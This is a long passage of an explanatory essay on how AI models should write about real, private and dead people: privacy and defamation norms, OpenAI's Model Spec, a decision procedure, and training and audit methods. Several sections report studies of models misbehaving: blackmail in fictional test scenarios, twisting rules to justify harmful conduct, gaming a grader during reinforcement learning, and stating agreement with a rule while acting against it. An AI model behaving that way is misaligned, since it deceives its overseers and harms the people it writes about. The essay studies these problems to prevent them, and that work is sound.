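A pupil who asks a chatbot to answer as Julius Caesar knows that Caesar is not replying. The exercise can teach a lot if the model stays close to what Caesar wrote and drops the role when the pupil asks what historians know. It misleads when the model, in the role of Caesar, states as fact something historians dispute, because "I ordered it" sounds like testimony.

Start-ups now use dead relatives' emails, photographs and voice recordings to build chatbots that imitate them, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Few state laws on digital replicas would apply to a private text conversation. If R.'s daughter asked such a chatbot why he broke into a house at 19, it would have to invent a motive unless he had explained it somewhere, and she might remember the answer as his. It could instead show her anything he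 had written about the break-in, or tell her that it does not know.

### When the label comes off

A clear label lets readers know which sentences they can rely on, and it protects a writer acting honestly. But it works only while it stays attached to the text. In 2012 the American satirical site *The Onion* named Kim Jong Un the sexiest man alive, and the website of China's *People's Daily* reported the award as news, with 55 photographs. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews advised users to eat a small rock every day, a joke that also came from *The Onion*. *The Onion* is well known for satire, but neither copy identified the material as satire.

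When people paste a text elsewhere, the part they are most likely to cut is a note above or below it. Signs of invention within the text, such as an impossible event, an obviously fictional narrator or exaggeration in every paragraph, are more likely to remain. A realistic fictional news report in which a real senator takes a bribe has none of these signs, so it becomes a false accusation once somebody removes the word "fiction" from the top. A model therefore has good reason to refuse that format while still writing a farce about the same senator.

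### The case for wide freedom

Satire is one of the few ways people without power can answer those who have it, and it needs exaggeration and unfairness to work. A model that refused to mock a prime minister, or insisted on balancing every joke, would in effect be protecting him. Critics also need room to be harsh. A reviewer can call a dead novelist's last three books worthless and has no duty to soften that judgment for the heirs.

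Novelists can describe people whom the archives barely mention, and much of that work would never appear if families had to approve each portrait. A model can produce a thousand cruel sketches in the time a satirist takes to write one, which is the usual objection to letting models write them. That speed is a reason to stop a user from flooding a network with sketches, but not to refuse a request for one.

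The argument is much weaker for private individuals. A writer who mocks a minister is commenting on how she uses her office. The public has no stake in anything a writer could mock about R., and his children would be among the few people likely to read the mockery. A novelist who needs a bus driver with a burglary in his past can give him another name and town without weakening the novel.

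## From the norms to a written rule for a model

Editors, judges and Wikipedia's volunteers mostly apply these norms one case at a time. A developer whose model answers millions of questions has to set them down in advance in a *written rule*, a document that states how the model should behave and guides its training and testing. OpenAI's written rule is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour.

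### OpenAI's rules on real people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level rule. A user or an *operator* (a company that builds its own product on the model) can set aside a user-level rule by asking explicitly.

The privacy rule is at root level. The model must refuse requests for people's private or sensitive details, even if anyone could find them on the Web. That would cover the home addresses Grok gave to reporters. For public figures, the model should supply information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, it should give the office number but not the personal one. OpenAI also counts needless refusals as violations, such as declining to list estate agents in a Texas town because they are private individuals.

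The rule against "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" is only a user-level rule, so a user can waive it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a balding professor asks the model to mock him, and the model should comply. But the rule also lets a user waive the protection on somebody else's behalf. A user who explicitly requests a cruel paragraph about R. is waiving a protection that mattered to R.'s children, not to the user.

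OpenAI lists the spread of inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the risks of its models, but its remedies are the same for every topic. The model should look things up, hedge, or admit that it can't answer confidently. It should also leave out uncertain details that the answer does not need, which is good advice for biographies. A model that followed this advice would probably have left the untraceable charity out of Brandon Hunter's obituary.

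The 2025 text has no rule on defamation, the dead or old convictions. It does not define a public figure, so it is unclear whether a head teacher or a parish priest counts as one. It also leaves open whether a burglary that a newspaper reported from open court is "private or sensitive". Under the text, the model should give competing viewpoints attention in proportion to their support, but no similar rule covers the facts of a person's life. A three-sentence account with one sentence on R.'s burglary would not clearly break any rule.

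OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Care is the value most relevant to accounts of people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. R.'s children are among those affected by an account of him. The professional norms could be those of a reporter, a biographer or a funeral director, who would each write something different.

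Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy closely, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The levels of authority remain, and users can still override user-level rules. The stated purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and breaches of the law. Mowshowitz dislikes this change because it gives less emphasis to physical harm, but it is an improvement for the people whom a model describes.

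Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases. The 2025 examples on privacy had the same weakness. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should hand over employees' credit card numbers, and a model that has learned to refuse this still has no guidance on how to handle a burglary committed 39 years ago.

A model may not follow even a clear rule. OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In 2026, when the privacy rule was already in force, ChatGPT gave the journalist Novak his own old phone number and address. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in developers' published rules, using language models to write the test questions and judge the answers.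 It found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines defamation law, press codes, court rulings on old convictions and Wikipedia's rules on living people. It does not come from any developer's document. It applies separately to each *damaging claim*, meaning a statement that would make readers think worse of the person or could put them in danger.

1. Work out which person the user means. If several people share the name, sort the sources by person, and set aside any source that could be about either.
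2. Find support for the claim. The source must be about this person and must support the claim as worded. If there is no such source, leave the claim out, because "reportedly" does not repair it.
3. Ask whether the claim is private. Home addresses, health, sexual life and details about children stay out even when they are true and easy to find, unless they bear on a public role, as President Mitterrand's cancer did.
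4. Ask whether the claim is relevant to this account. The test for old convictions works for most other discreditable facts too.
5. Decide how much space the claim deserves and where it belongs in this kind of text.
6. Give its date, its source and its legal status: whether the person was accused, charged or convicted, and whether a court later overturned the conviction.

The model leaves out any claim that fails one of the first four steps but keeps the rest of the answer. Flattering claims also have to pass the first two steps, since an invented medal misleads readers too.

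OpenAI's advice on ambiguous questions needs adjusting for the first step. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume they mean the city in New York, answer, and mention the assumption. A wrong guess there wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a wrong guess about which R. somebody means can link a bus driver to a murder, and the user may never notice. The model should therefore guess only when something besides the name points to one person.

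The steps are the same for the living and the dead, but they give different results.

| Step | Living | Recently dead | Long dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A mix-up can cost somebody a job | Confirm the death as well as the name | A living namesake may be at risk |
| Support | A reliable source about this person | The same, since the person can no longer reply | Uncertain claims may appear with the evidence for and against them |
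| Privacy | Strong protection | Strong for intimate facts and for relatives' details | Weak, except for details about living people |
| Relevance | The age of a conviction favours silence | Relatives' grief favours silence | Historical interest usually decides |
| Weight | Leave room for the person's later life | Follow the conventions of the notice or obituary | Follow the balance of historical work |
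| Status | Check whether a charge has since been dropped | Note if the person died before a trial | Explain if the act is no longer a crime |

The change from the standards for the recently dead to those for the long dead is gradual. It should come later for victims of atrocities and sooner for people who held power.

### A short biography of R.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of R., and the system's search finds a death notice, a newspaper feature about the boxing club, a 1987 court report and a dozen articles about the murderer's trial.

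The system first has to separate the two men these documents describe. The death notice and the feature both mention the buses and the club, so they belong together. The articles about the trial describe the other man, who is in prison. The court report is harder to match because it gives only a name, an age and a street. If the age and street match the bus driver's, the system can assign the burglary to R; otherwise it drops the claim.

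At the second step, the murder fails as a claim about R., since no source about him supports it. The burglary passes if the court report is about him. It also passes the third step, because the court sat in public and the offence revealed nothing intimate. It fails the fourth, since it was one offence at 19 with no connection to the rest of the account. The last two steps therefore have nothing to settle. Here is a poor answer:

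> R. (1968–2026) was a convicted burglar and bus driver who reportedly served time for murder. After his release he turned his life around, founding a boxing club that kept hundreds of teenagers off the streets. He leaves a son, and a daughter who runs the bakery on Mill Street.

And a good one:

> At least two men have had this name. One was a bus driver who ran a youth boxing club for twenty years. He died in 2026, aged 58, and had two children. The other is serving a sentence for murder. If you tell me which man you mean, or where he lived, I can add more.

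The worst fault in the poor answer is that it attributes to this man a murder from the other man's record. The model merged the two records and invented a release from prison and a change of heart to connect them. Readers would probably find that story touching and so have little reason to check it. No source mentions hundreds of teenagers or names the club's founder. The birth year is also a guess, because a man who died in 2026 aged 58 could have been born in 1967 or 1968.

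The poor answer also opens with the burglary, without giving its date or R.'s age at the time, and tells any reader where to find his daughter. The good answer mentions that he had children but gives nothing that would identify them.

The good answer mentions the murderer, who is entitled to the same procedure. His conviction is well supported and still stands, and it is the reason people have heard of him. Mentioning him also protects R., because a reader who later comes across the trial will know it concerned someone else. If the user had asked about "R., who drove the number 12 bus", the system could have left the murderer out.

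If R. had linked the burglary to the club in the newspaper feature, the burglary would pass the fourth step. The model would then apply the fifth and sixth steps and write a sentence such as "A court convicted him of burglary in 1987, when he was 19, and he later told the local paper that this was why he started the club." This sentence would come after the description of his work on the buses. A historian writing about the town in 2090 could include the burglary even without such a remark from R., if burglary was part of the subject.

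### Claims that come from the user

OpenAI lets its model summarise, translate or reformat private material that the user has pasted in, for example by extracting names and phone numbers from an alumni directory, provided the model adds no private material of its own. The user must paste in the material itself, not just a link or a title. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so reworking it adds little risk.

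That is a good argument for summarising a news report the user already has. It is weaker when the user means to publish the result, because the harm then comes from the claim reaching new readers, and a fluent text may persuade more of them. Suppose a user wants a post warning the neighbours that a named builder is a thief. The model has only the user's word for it. It can help the user describe what happened, for example that they paid a deposit in March and nobody came, and advise them to leave out the word "thief". A flat refusal would be wrong, because people who have been cheated have a good reason to warn others.

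If a user asks a question that contains a false claim, such as why R. the bus driver killed his victim, the model should first correct the mistake.

### Background checks

An operator might instruct the model to report everything it can find about a job applicant. The operator cannot switch off OpenAI's privacy rule, but the 2025 text is unclear on whether the rule covers a public conviction. On a literal reading, the operator could also get around the rule by fetching the records itself, pasting them in and relying on the permission to summarise, because OpenAI often uses "user" to mean the operator as well.

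Operators should be able to change what counts as relevant, since an employer hiring a bookkeeper has a reason to ask about fraud that a curious neighbour lacks. They should not be able to weaken the first two steps. The model should require a second identifier, such as a date of birth, because a name alone does not show whose record it is. Without a second identifier, it should report the record as unmatched. It should also leave out convictions that are spent for the job in question.

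### Flattering falsehoods from relatives

R.'s son asks for an obituary that describes his father as a decorated soldier, and adds that his father never served but would have liked the idea. OpenAI's rule against lying protects third parties as well as users, but it is a user-level rule, so an explicit request can override it. OpenAI permits invented facts in satire because readers don't expect them to be true, but readers of an obituary expect at least the claims about medals to be true. The better rule is to decline to invent the medal and offer to write about what the son admired in his father.

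The model usually cannot check what a family tells it, and it should not demand proof from people in mourning. It can accept their account unless they admit that a claim is false or the material they supply contradicts it.

A request to add that R. "was never in trouble with the police" is more awkward if the model knows about the burglary, because correcting the sentence might reveal it to a son who has never heard of it. In an example from OpenAI, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5, and the model should decline because either answer reveals something about the number. For the obituary, the model could advise leaving the sentence out, as it would for any obituary, since the family cannot be sure it is true and readers may wonder why it is there. The model would give the same advice about a man with no record, so the advice reveals nothing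 about R.'s past.

### Countries whose laws disagree

OpenAI tells its model to obey applicable law, which may depend on where the operator and the user are. OpenAI does not mention where the person described lives, although a false account often does the most damage there. If local law requires the model to omit something that OpenAI's rules allow, the model must state in each answer what type of information is missing and why.

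This is a good safeguard against censorship. A user in a country that protects its dead rulers from criticism would at least learn that the answer is incomplete. For a private individual, the same notice could do the harm the law was meant to prevent, because "This answer omits a criminal conviction under local law" reveals nearly everything. A developer can avoid the problem by making the omission part of its general rule, so that R.'s burglary stays out of a short biography in every country and no notice is needed. Notices would then appear mainly where a government demands silence about something that belongs in the account.

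### Fixed rules and judgement

Developers disagree about how much to leave to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue more. He thinks the 2026 revision increased the difference, even though OpenAI now organises its rules around values.

OpenAI argues that a model could work out some of its defaults from general principles, but that doing so in each conversation would be impractical and would make its behaviour harder to predict. Two people with the same record should get the same treatment, which is hard to promise without fixed rules. A user can also talk a model out of a judgement more easily than out of a prohibition.

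Simple rules about people soon produce bad results. A ban on mentioning convictions more than ten years old would hide a nurse's conviction for stealing morphine from her patients. A rule against calling anyone a criminal unless they were convicted would prevent a model from explaining what Jimmy Savile did, since he died before any trial.

The rule should make some steps of the procedure fixed requirements and leave others to judgement. Identity and support should be fixed, because hardly any account is improved by an accusation that is about the wrong person or has no source. The ban on giving out private home addresses should also be fixed. Relevance and weight need judgement, which a developer can guide with worked examples where the answer is not obvious, such as the nurse's shoplifting beside the nurse's morphine. Some examples should be cases where leaving the fact out is the mistake.

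### The cost of refusal

Developers have an incentive to make their models decline to write about private individuals at all. This might seem the safest policy because nobody sues over a refusal to write a biography, but one false accusation can lead to years in court.

If a model described only well-known people, it would mainly harm those who have left few traces. It would describe R.'s namesake because of his crime, but not R. Everyone who typed the name would read about a murderer, including teenagers from the boxing club who wanted to remember their coach. The policy would also leave out most nurses, union organisers and founders of village schools.

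OpenAI's 2025 text makes no exception for informational or historical purposes in its ban on sensitive personal data, and it does not exclude the dead. Read literally, it would deprive journalists and historians of a useful tool. A local reporter may need to know whether the man bidding for a care-home contract has a conviction for neglect, and he may be a private individual by any ordinary definition. A historian could upload an asylum register from 1890 and have the model transcribe it, but the model could not tell her what published studies have found about a named patient. OpenAI probably did not intend this, and a model might well answer her because OpenAI also says that what counts as private depends on context, but adding a sentence about the long dead would remove the doubt.

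Asking users to explain themselves is an imperfect solution, because a stalker can claim to be a historian. OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour forbid its model to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For accounts of people, the model can usually judge by the request itself. A question about burglary trials in the 1980s looks like research, but a question about where a woman now lives does not, whatever reason the user gives.

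OpenAI prefers that a model answer as much of a request as the rules allow and briefly explain what is missing, instead of refusing. The procedure similarly removes claims instead of people, though the model does not mention facts it left out as irrelevant. The model then needs to refuse completely only when the request consists of forbidden material, such as a list of a private person's addresses and daily movements.

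## Training a model to follow the rule

A developer has to train a model on a written rule before the model will follow it reliably. No published study appears to have trained a model to decide which true facts belong in an account of a person, or to follow a whole procedure like the one applied to R. Researchers have trained models to do related things, such as refuse dangerous requests and keep a user's private information from people who should not see it. Much of what they found should carry over.

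### Building the examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) built training conversations from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They divided the constitution into sections and had a model invent situations to which each section applied. For each situation, the model drafted and improved a user's request, drafted an answer, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in its prompt. In fictional test scenarios, the trained model did something unethical, such as blackmail, about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the final rewrite.

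A developer could adapt this pipeline to accounts of people:

1. Invent people, and write documents about them.
2. Write varied requests for accounts of these people.
3. Have a model draft an answer to each request.
4. Have a model criticise each draft against the written rule and revise it.
5. Save the results as examples to imitate or as pairs to compare.
6. Train the model, then test it on kinds of request it has not met.

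Invented people are safer to use in training examples than real ones, because an example about a real bus driver could spread a false claim about him. The developer also knows everything that is true of an invented person, so errors are easy to find.

The documents should go into the request, as they would with retrieval. If an example answers "Who was R.?" with facts that appear nowhere in the request, the model may learn to state things it cannot know. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that teaching new information through chat examples has this effect, because the model may learn that an assistant makes things up about the topic. Some requests should therefore include no documents, and the model should answer those by saying that it has no reliable information.

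The requests need to cover more than biographies. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply written policies, includes useful starting points on defamation, such as an exposé of a local business owner based on anonymous tips and a letter demanding that a blogger remove rumours of adultery. To write the letter, the model has to repeat a damaging claim to help the person it harms.

The poor biography of R illustrates the criticism step. A model working through the six steps should find that no source about this man supports the murder claim, and that the last sentence leads readers to his daughter. It then writes the better answer. That answer alone is a *demonstration* for the model to imitate. Together, the two answers form a *preference pair*, which trains the model to favour the better one.

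The final test has to differ from the training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios much like those in their test, the model did better on the test but not on separate measures of misconduct. A developer who trains on obituaries and background checks should test on retirement speeches and local history plaques.

### The main methods

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses both kinds of example. TDWI's *constitutional ai* (2026) explains that the model first trains on its own revised answers. It then writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which answer in each pair better follows the principles. Those judgements train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and the scores guide further training.

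Developers have to choose how specific the principles should be. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) points out that training one trait at a time requires separate prompts and principles for each, and explores using a single principle about the good of humanity instead. The extra work of specific principles is worthwhile for accounts of people, because a general commitment to fairness is not enough for a model to decide whether a spent conviction belongs in a background check.

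Demonstrations work better when they include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A demonstration about R. should therefore sometimes include the reasons for the assistant's choice, though not in the biography itself, where they would reveal the burglary.

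*Deliberative alignment*, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers. This suits a procedure with several steps, because the model can check which R. a court report describes before writing anything. But if a product displays the reasoning, R.'s daughter could learn of the burglary from it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained this way can retain unsafe behaviour from the base model even after learning the reasoning patterns of a stronger one. OpenAI calls such techniques helpful but incomplete.

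A developer can also teach the rule by training the model on documents before any demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two copies of a small model identical demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions.

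They also tested two larger models for unethical behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the rule, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With many more demonstrations, the method based on deliberative alignment caught up on Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues also found that adding reasons to a bare list of rules made the models less likely to twist a rule to justify harmful conduct. Qwen2.5-32B twisted rules this way in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. A model given only a bare privacy rule might cite it to hide a minister's fraud.

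*Preference optimisation* trains a model directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It can also make the model overconfident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four families of small open models. After preference optimisation, the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as confidence minus accuracy, rose by about nine percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. Developers who use this method should check afterwards that the model has not become more likely to guess birthdays.

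In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The published work closest to writing about people uses this method to teach *contextual integrity*, the idea that whether sharing a fact is appropriate depends on the setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced improper disclosures while keeping the model useful. *It Takes Two* (2026) similarly divides the information for each task into what the model may use and what it should suppress.

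A rule on relevance needs a similar division, but these studies concern assistants that handle private information for a user. Such an assistant mainly has to decide what to pass on, while a biographer also has to find out whether a claim is true and which person it describes.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Suppose every demonstration about a private individual with an old conviction leaves the conviction out. The model could learn the relevance test, but it could equally learn never to mention crime, or to say only pleasant things. All three policies fit the training examples, but they produce different answers after training.

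In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of ambiguity. Their models chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained one model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

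A few examples that distinguish between two policies can therefore matter more than thousands that do not. A small number of carefully written examples can help a model learn the rule, but even a few answers that reward gossip can undermine it.

A *one-fact pair* consists of two requests that are identical except for one fact, chosen to show whether that fact should change the answer.

| Starting case | Changed fact | Short account before the change | After |
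|---|---|---|---|
| A retired nurse stole from a shop as a student | She stole morphine from her patients | Omits the theft | Mentions it |
| R. committed a burglary at 19 | He told a newspaper that it led him to start the club | Omits the burglary | Mentions it after his work |
| A councillor took a bribe last year | A court has overturned the conviction | Mentions the conviction | Omits it, or says that a court overturned it |
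| An applicant has a recent fraud conviction | The job no longer involves money | Reports it | Omits it unless it is relevant in another way |
| A man committed a murder thirty years ago | He committed it fifty years ago | Mentions it | Still mentions it |

For each request, the developer writes one answer with the conviction and one without, and marks the better one. In the nurse's case, the better answer to one request leaves out the theft from the shop, and the better answer to the other includes the theft of morphine. A model that never mentions crime would get only one of these right, as would a model that always mentions it. To get both right, a model has to consider whether the crime is connected to her work. The pair also prevents the model from relying on length, since the longer answer is better for only one of the requests.

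The relevance test has six considerations. If each had only two values, there would be 64 combinations and 192 pairs that differ in exactly one consideration. A developer could write all of these for one invented person, then do the same for others. In many pairs, as with the murder, the answer should stay the same. Those pairs teach the model not to overreact to a single fact.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a similar technique to train reward models. It generates answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality, and adds pairs labeled as ties to teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant ones. For writing about people, a tied pair could be two accounts that are identical except for the person's name, with each name common in a different country. The reward model should score both equally.

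Another useful pair separates not knowing a fact from declining to share it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) matches requests of both types, including requests for contact details and personal records. If the documents contain the address of R.'s daughter, the model should decline to give it, without pretending not to have it. If they don't contain it, the model can say so.

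One-fact pairs have to cover every part of the rule. Baines and colleagues discussed two of the charter's seven clauses in the earlier documents but left them out of the later examples. The documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so neither model followed them reliably. A developer who demonstrates the relevance test but only describes the identity check should expect the model to confuse people who share a name.

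### A scoring rule for uncertain claims

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, OpenAI proposes a different scoring rule in its paper on hallucination. A right answer earns one point. *Abstention*, which means declining to assert a claim because the model is not sure enough of it, earns nothing. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

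p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which is a slip. Suppose a model is 80% confident that R. was born in 1967. At t = 0.9, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model should leave the year out.

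The rule can reverse a ranking of models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of this work, reports results on 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average about −6.7 points a question and GPT-5-mini about −1.7.

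In the same work, four leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were told the threshold. They abstained more as it rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. It helped to have the system write two answers and abstain unless they agreed. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. This check should catch an invented birthday, which tends to change between attempts, but it may miss a conflation, since a model that links R.'s name to the murder could make the same mistake twice.

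Small models hardly respond to the stated threshold, t. Moon found that telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A model that declines many questions about private people may therefore not be weighing its confidence.

Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered 17%, compared with 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." After training with four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still made it answer questions it would otherwise have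 declined. Users often ask for short biographies, so developers should test whether asking for brevity has this effect.

### A higher threshold for accusations

The penalty is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. A penalty of nine may be too high for getting a birthday wrong, but it is surely too low for a false accusation of murder. OpenAI accepts that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely harm of an error, but considers this impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. For accounts of people, a developer can at least group claims by type. Accusations of crime, for example, could have a confidence threshold of 0.99, which implies a penalty of 99.

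Moon's results give an idea of the drawbacks of higher thresholds. In one experiment, a separate program estimated the probability that each answer was right and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. Averaged over 12 versions of small models, the results for 1,000 questions would be roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
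|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 325 | 135 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 30 | 335 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 5 | 440 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents about 130 errors and loses about 290 right answers. That trade is worth making for accusations of crime, but not for the dates of a footballer's transfers. Stronger models would lose fewer right answers because they are better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Retrieval reduces the loss further because the model can find a source instead of relying on memory, and a reporter checking a care-home bidder for convictions needs a source anyway.

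The program's estimates also depended on the questions used to adjust them. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, which ranged from popular to obscure subjects, the system did worse at 0.75 than one that never answered. A threshold tuned on questions about celebrities may fail in the same way on questions about little-known people, such as bus drivers.

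A high confidence threshold is not enough for accusations, however. A model that made a million accusations, each with 99% confidence, would still make about 10,000 false ones, and a confident model may still have no source. The model should therefore always need a source about this person that supports the claim. The threshold should apply to whether the source is about this person and says what the model thinks it says.

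Setting a high threshold only for damaging claims would also make accounts too favorable, because the model would leave out doubtful reports of crimes but keep doubtful reports of medals and charity work. The threshold for flattering claims can be lower than for accusations, but it should still exclude guesses.

### Rewarding accurate biographies

A biography contains many claims, so a single score for the whole is misleading. If each of ten claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Counting the whole biography as wrong for one error would lead the model to abstain even when nearly every sentence is sound. Scoring each claim separately lets the model keep the sound sentences and drop the doubtful ones.

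Checking an answer's facts during training is slow and difficult. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that the standard methods split an answer into single claims and check each against search results, which takes too long when every training attempt needs a score. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, is quicker, but even strong judges struggle to assess long answers.

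Researchers have tried several rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one that counts detail and relevance as well as factual accuracy, because a model rewarded only for accuracy could write one safe sentence and stop. Another reward checks the answer against retrieved documents and gives it one of two scores. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It prepares a checklist of facts in advance, rewards the model for covering them, and uses a separate reward model to score truthfulness.

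These methods aim for accurate and complete answers, but a complete answer about R. would be a bad one. If the checklist includes his burglary and his children's address, the model earns credit for mentioning them. A developer could use the written rule to sort the facts about each invented person into those the account needs, those it may include and those it should omit, and reward or penalise the model accordingly. The sorting would have to depend on the request, since a study of local burglary and an obituary need different facts.

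### How the training can go wrong

The model may learn to refuse whenever a request combines a name with a crime. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) observes that most refusal training addresses broad harmful categories, and that teaching a model where to refuse within a wider topic is a different problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that contained only a refusal, only the reasons, or both. Models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 examples. A training example about a person can give the reason for omitting an address and then complete the rest of the biography.

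A model may also hedge instead of choosing. "Some sources suggest that R. may have had legal difficulties" damages him without telling the reader anything definite. The grader should treat this as an accusation, not an abstention. Graders do not always agree on which replies are abstentions. In Moon's main tests, 7.7% of replies counted as abstentions although their first sentence did not state an abstention, and a stricter program missed nearly all of these for three of the four model families.

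Training may also leave a model too willing to accept what the user says. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes defamation checks in which the developers asked the Swiss model about a lawsuit that did not exist. The model almost always rejected the premise, except in the one language tested that has little training text. Training requests should include false premises about both crimes and honours. They should also include true premises that sound unlikely, or the model may learn to contradict every user who mentions a conviction.

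Reinforcement learning adds the risk that a model learns to satisfy the grader without following the rule. If the grader rewards warnings about namesakes, the model may begin every biography with "At least two men have had this name", even when there is only one. If it rewards detail, the model may add plausible claims that the grader cannot check. A developer can look for these habits by having people read some of the highest-scoring answers and by using a different grader for the final test. Asking the model whether it agrees with the rule cannot replace these checks. In the shipping experiment, the charter-trained models endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, even though one had mostly switched to profit.

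A model's care can also vary with the language and the name. The Apertus developers found large differences between languages and between the names of private people, although most answers were refusals. A developer could translate the one-fact pairs, but translation alone would miss local differences in names, legal terms and what counts as a spent conviction. People who know those conventions should write some of the examples. The developer should also report results for each language separately, because a model with a good average may still accept an invented lawsuit in one language.

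## Auditing accounts of people at scale

A developer usually learns that its model has accused the wrong person when that person complains. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, searched incident databases, legal complaints and earlier research for false generated statements about people. They found very few documented cases, many of which had led to a complaint, and called for a dedicated test. An *audit* is meant to find such errors before anyone complains. The auditor asks a system for accounts of many people, checks them, and estimates how often they contain errors.

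### Choosing the names

An auditor who takes names from Wikipedia will mostly test the people models describe best. The sample also needs people about whom errors are likely or especially harmful.

| Characteristic | People to include | Error this may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | National figures, local figures, private individuals | Invented details about little-known people |
| Living or dead | Living, recently dead, long dead | A dead person described as alive, or the reverse |
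| Shared name | People who share a name with a celebrity or a criminal, and people who don't | Conflation |
| Criminal record | No record, a dropped charge, a spent conviction, a serious conviction | Invented, outdated or irrelevant crimes |
| Part in reported crimes | Reporters, lawyers, witnesses, whistleblowers | Role confusion |
| Country and language | Places with much and with little training text | Less care in some languages |

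Combining three levels of prominence, three life statuses, shared or unshared names, four kinds of record and ten languages gives 720 groups. An audit of 30,000 answers would have about 42 for each group, and would more often than not miss a fault that affected 1% of a group's answers. The auditor therefore has to decide which combinations matter most and test the others with fewer answers.

Audits should test shared names more often than they come up in real requests, but the estimate of the overall failure rate then has to correct for the extra tests. If the system fails on 2% of shared names and 0.1% of others, an audit split evenly between the two will find a failure rate of 1.05%. If only 5% of real requests involve shared names, the failure rate in actual use is about 0.2%.

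### Varying the request

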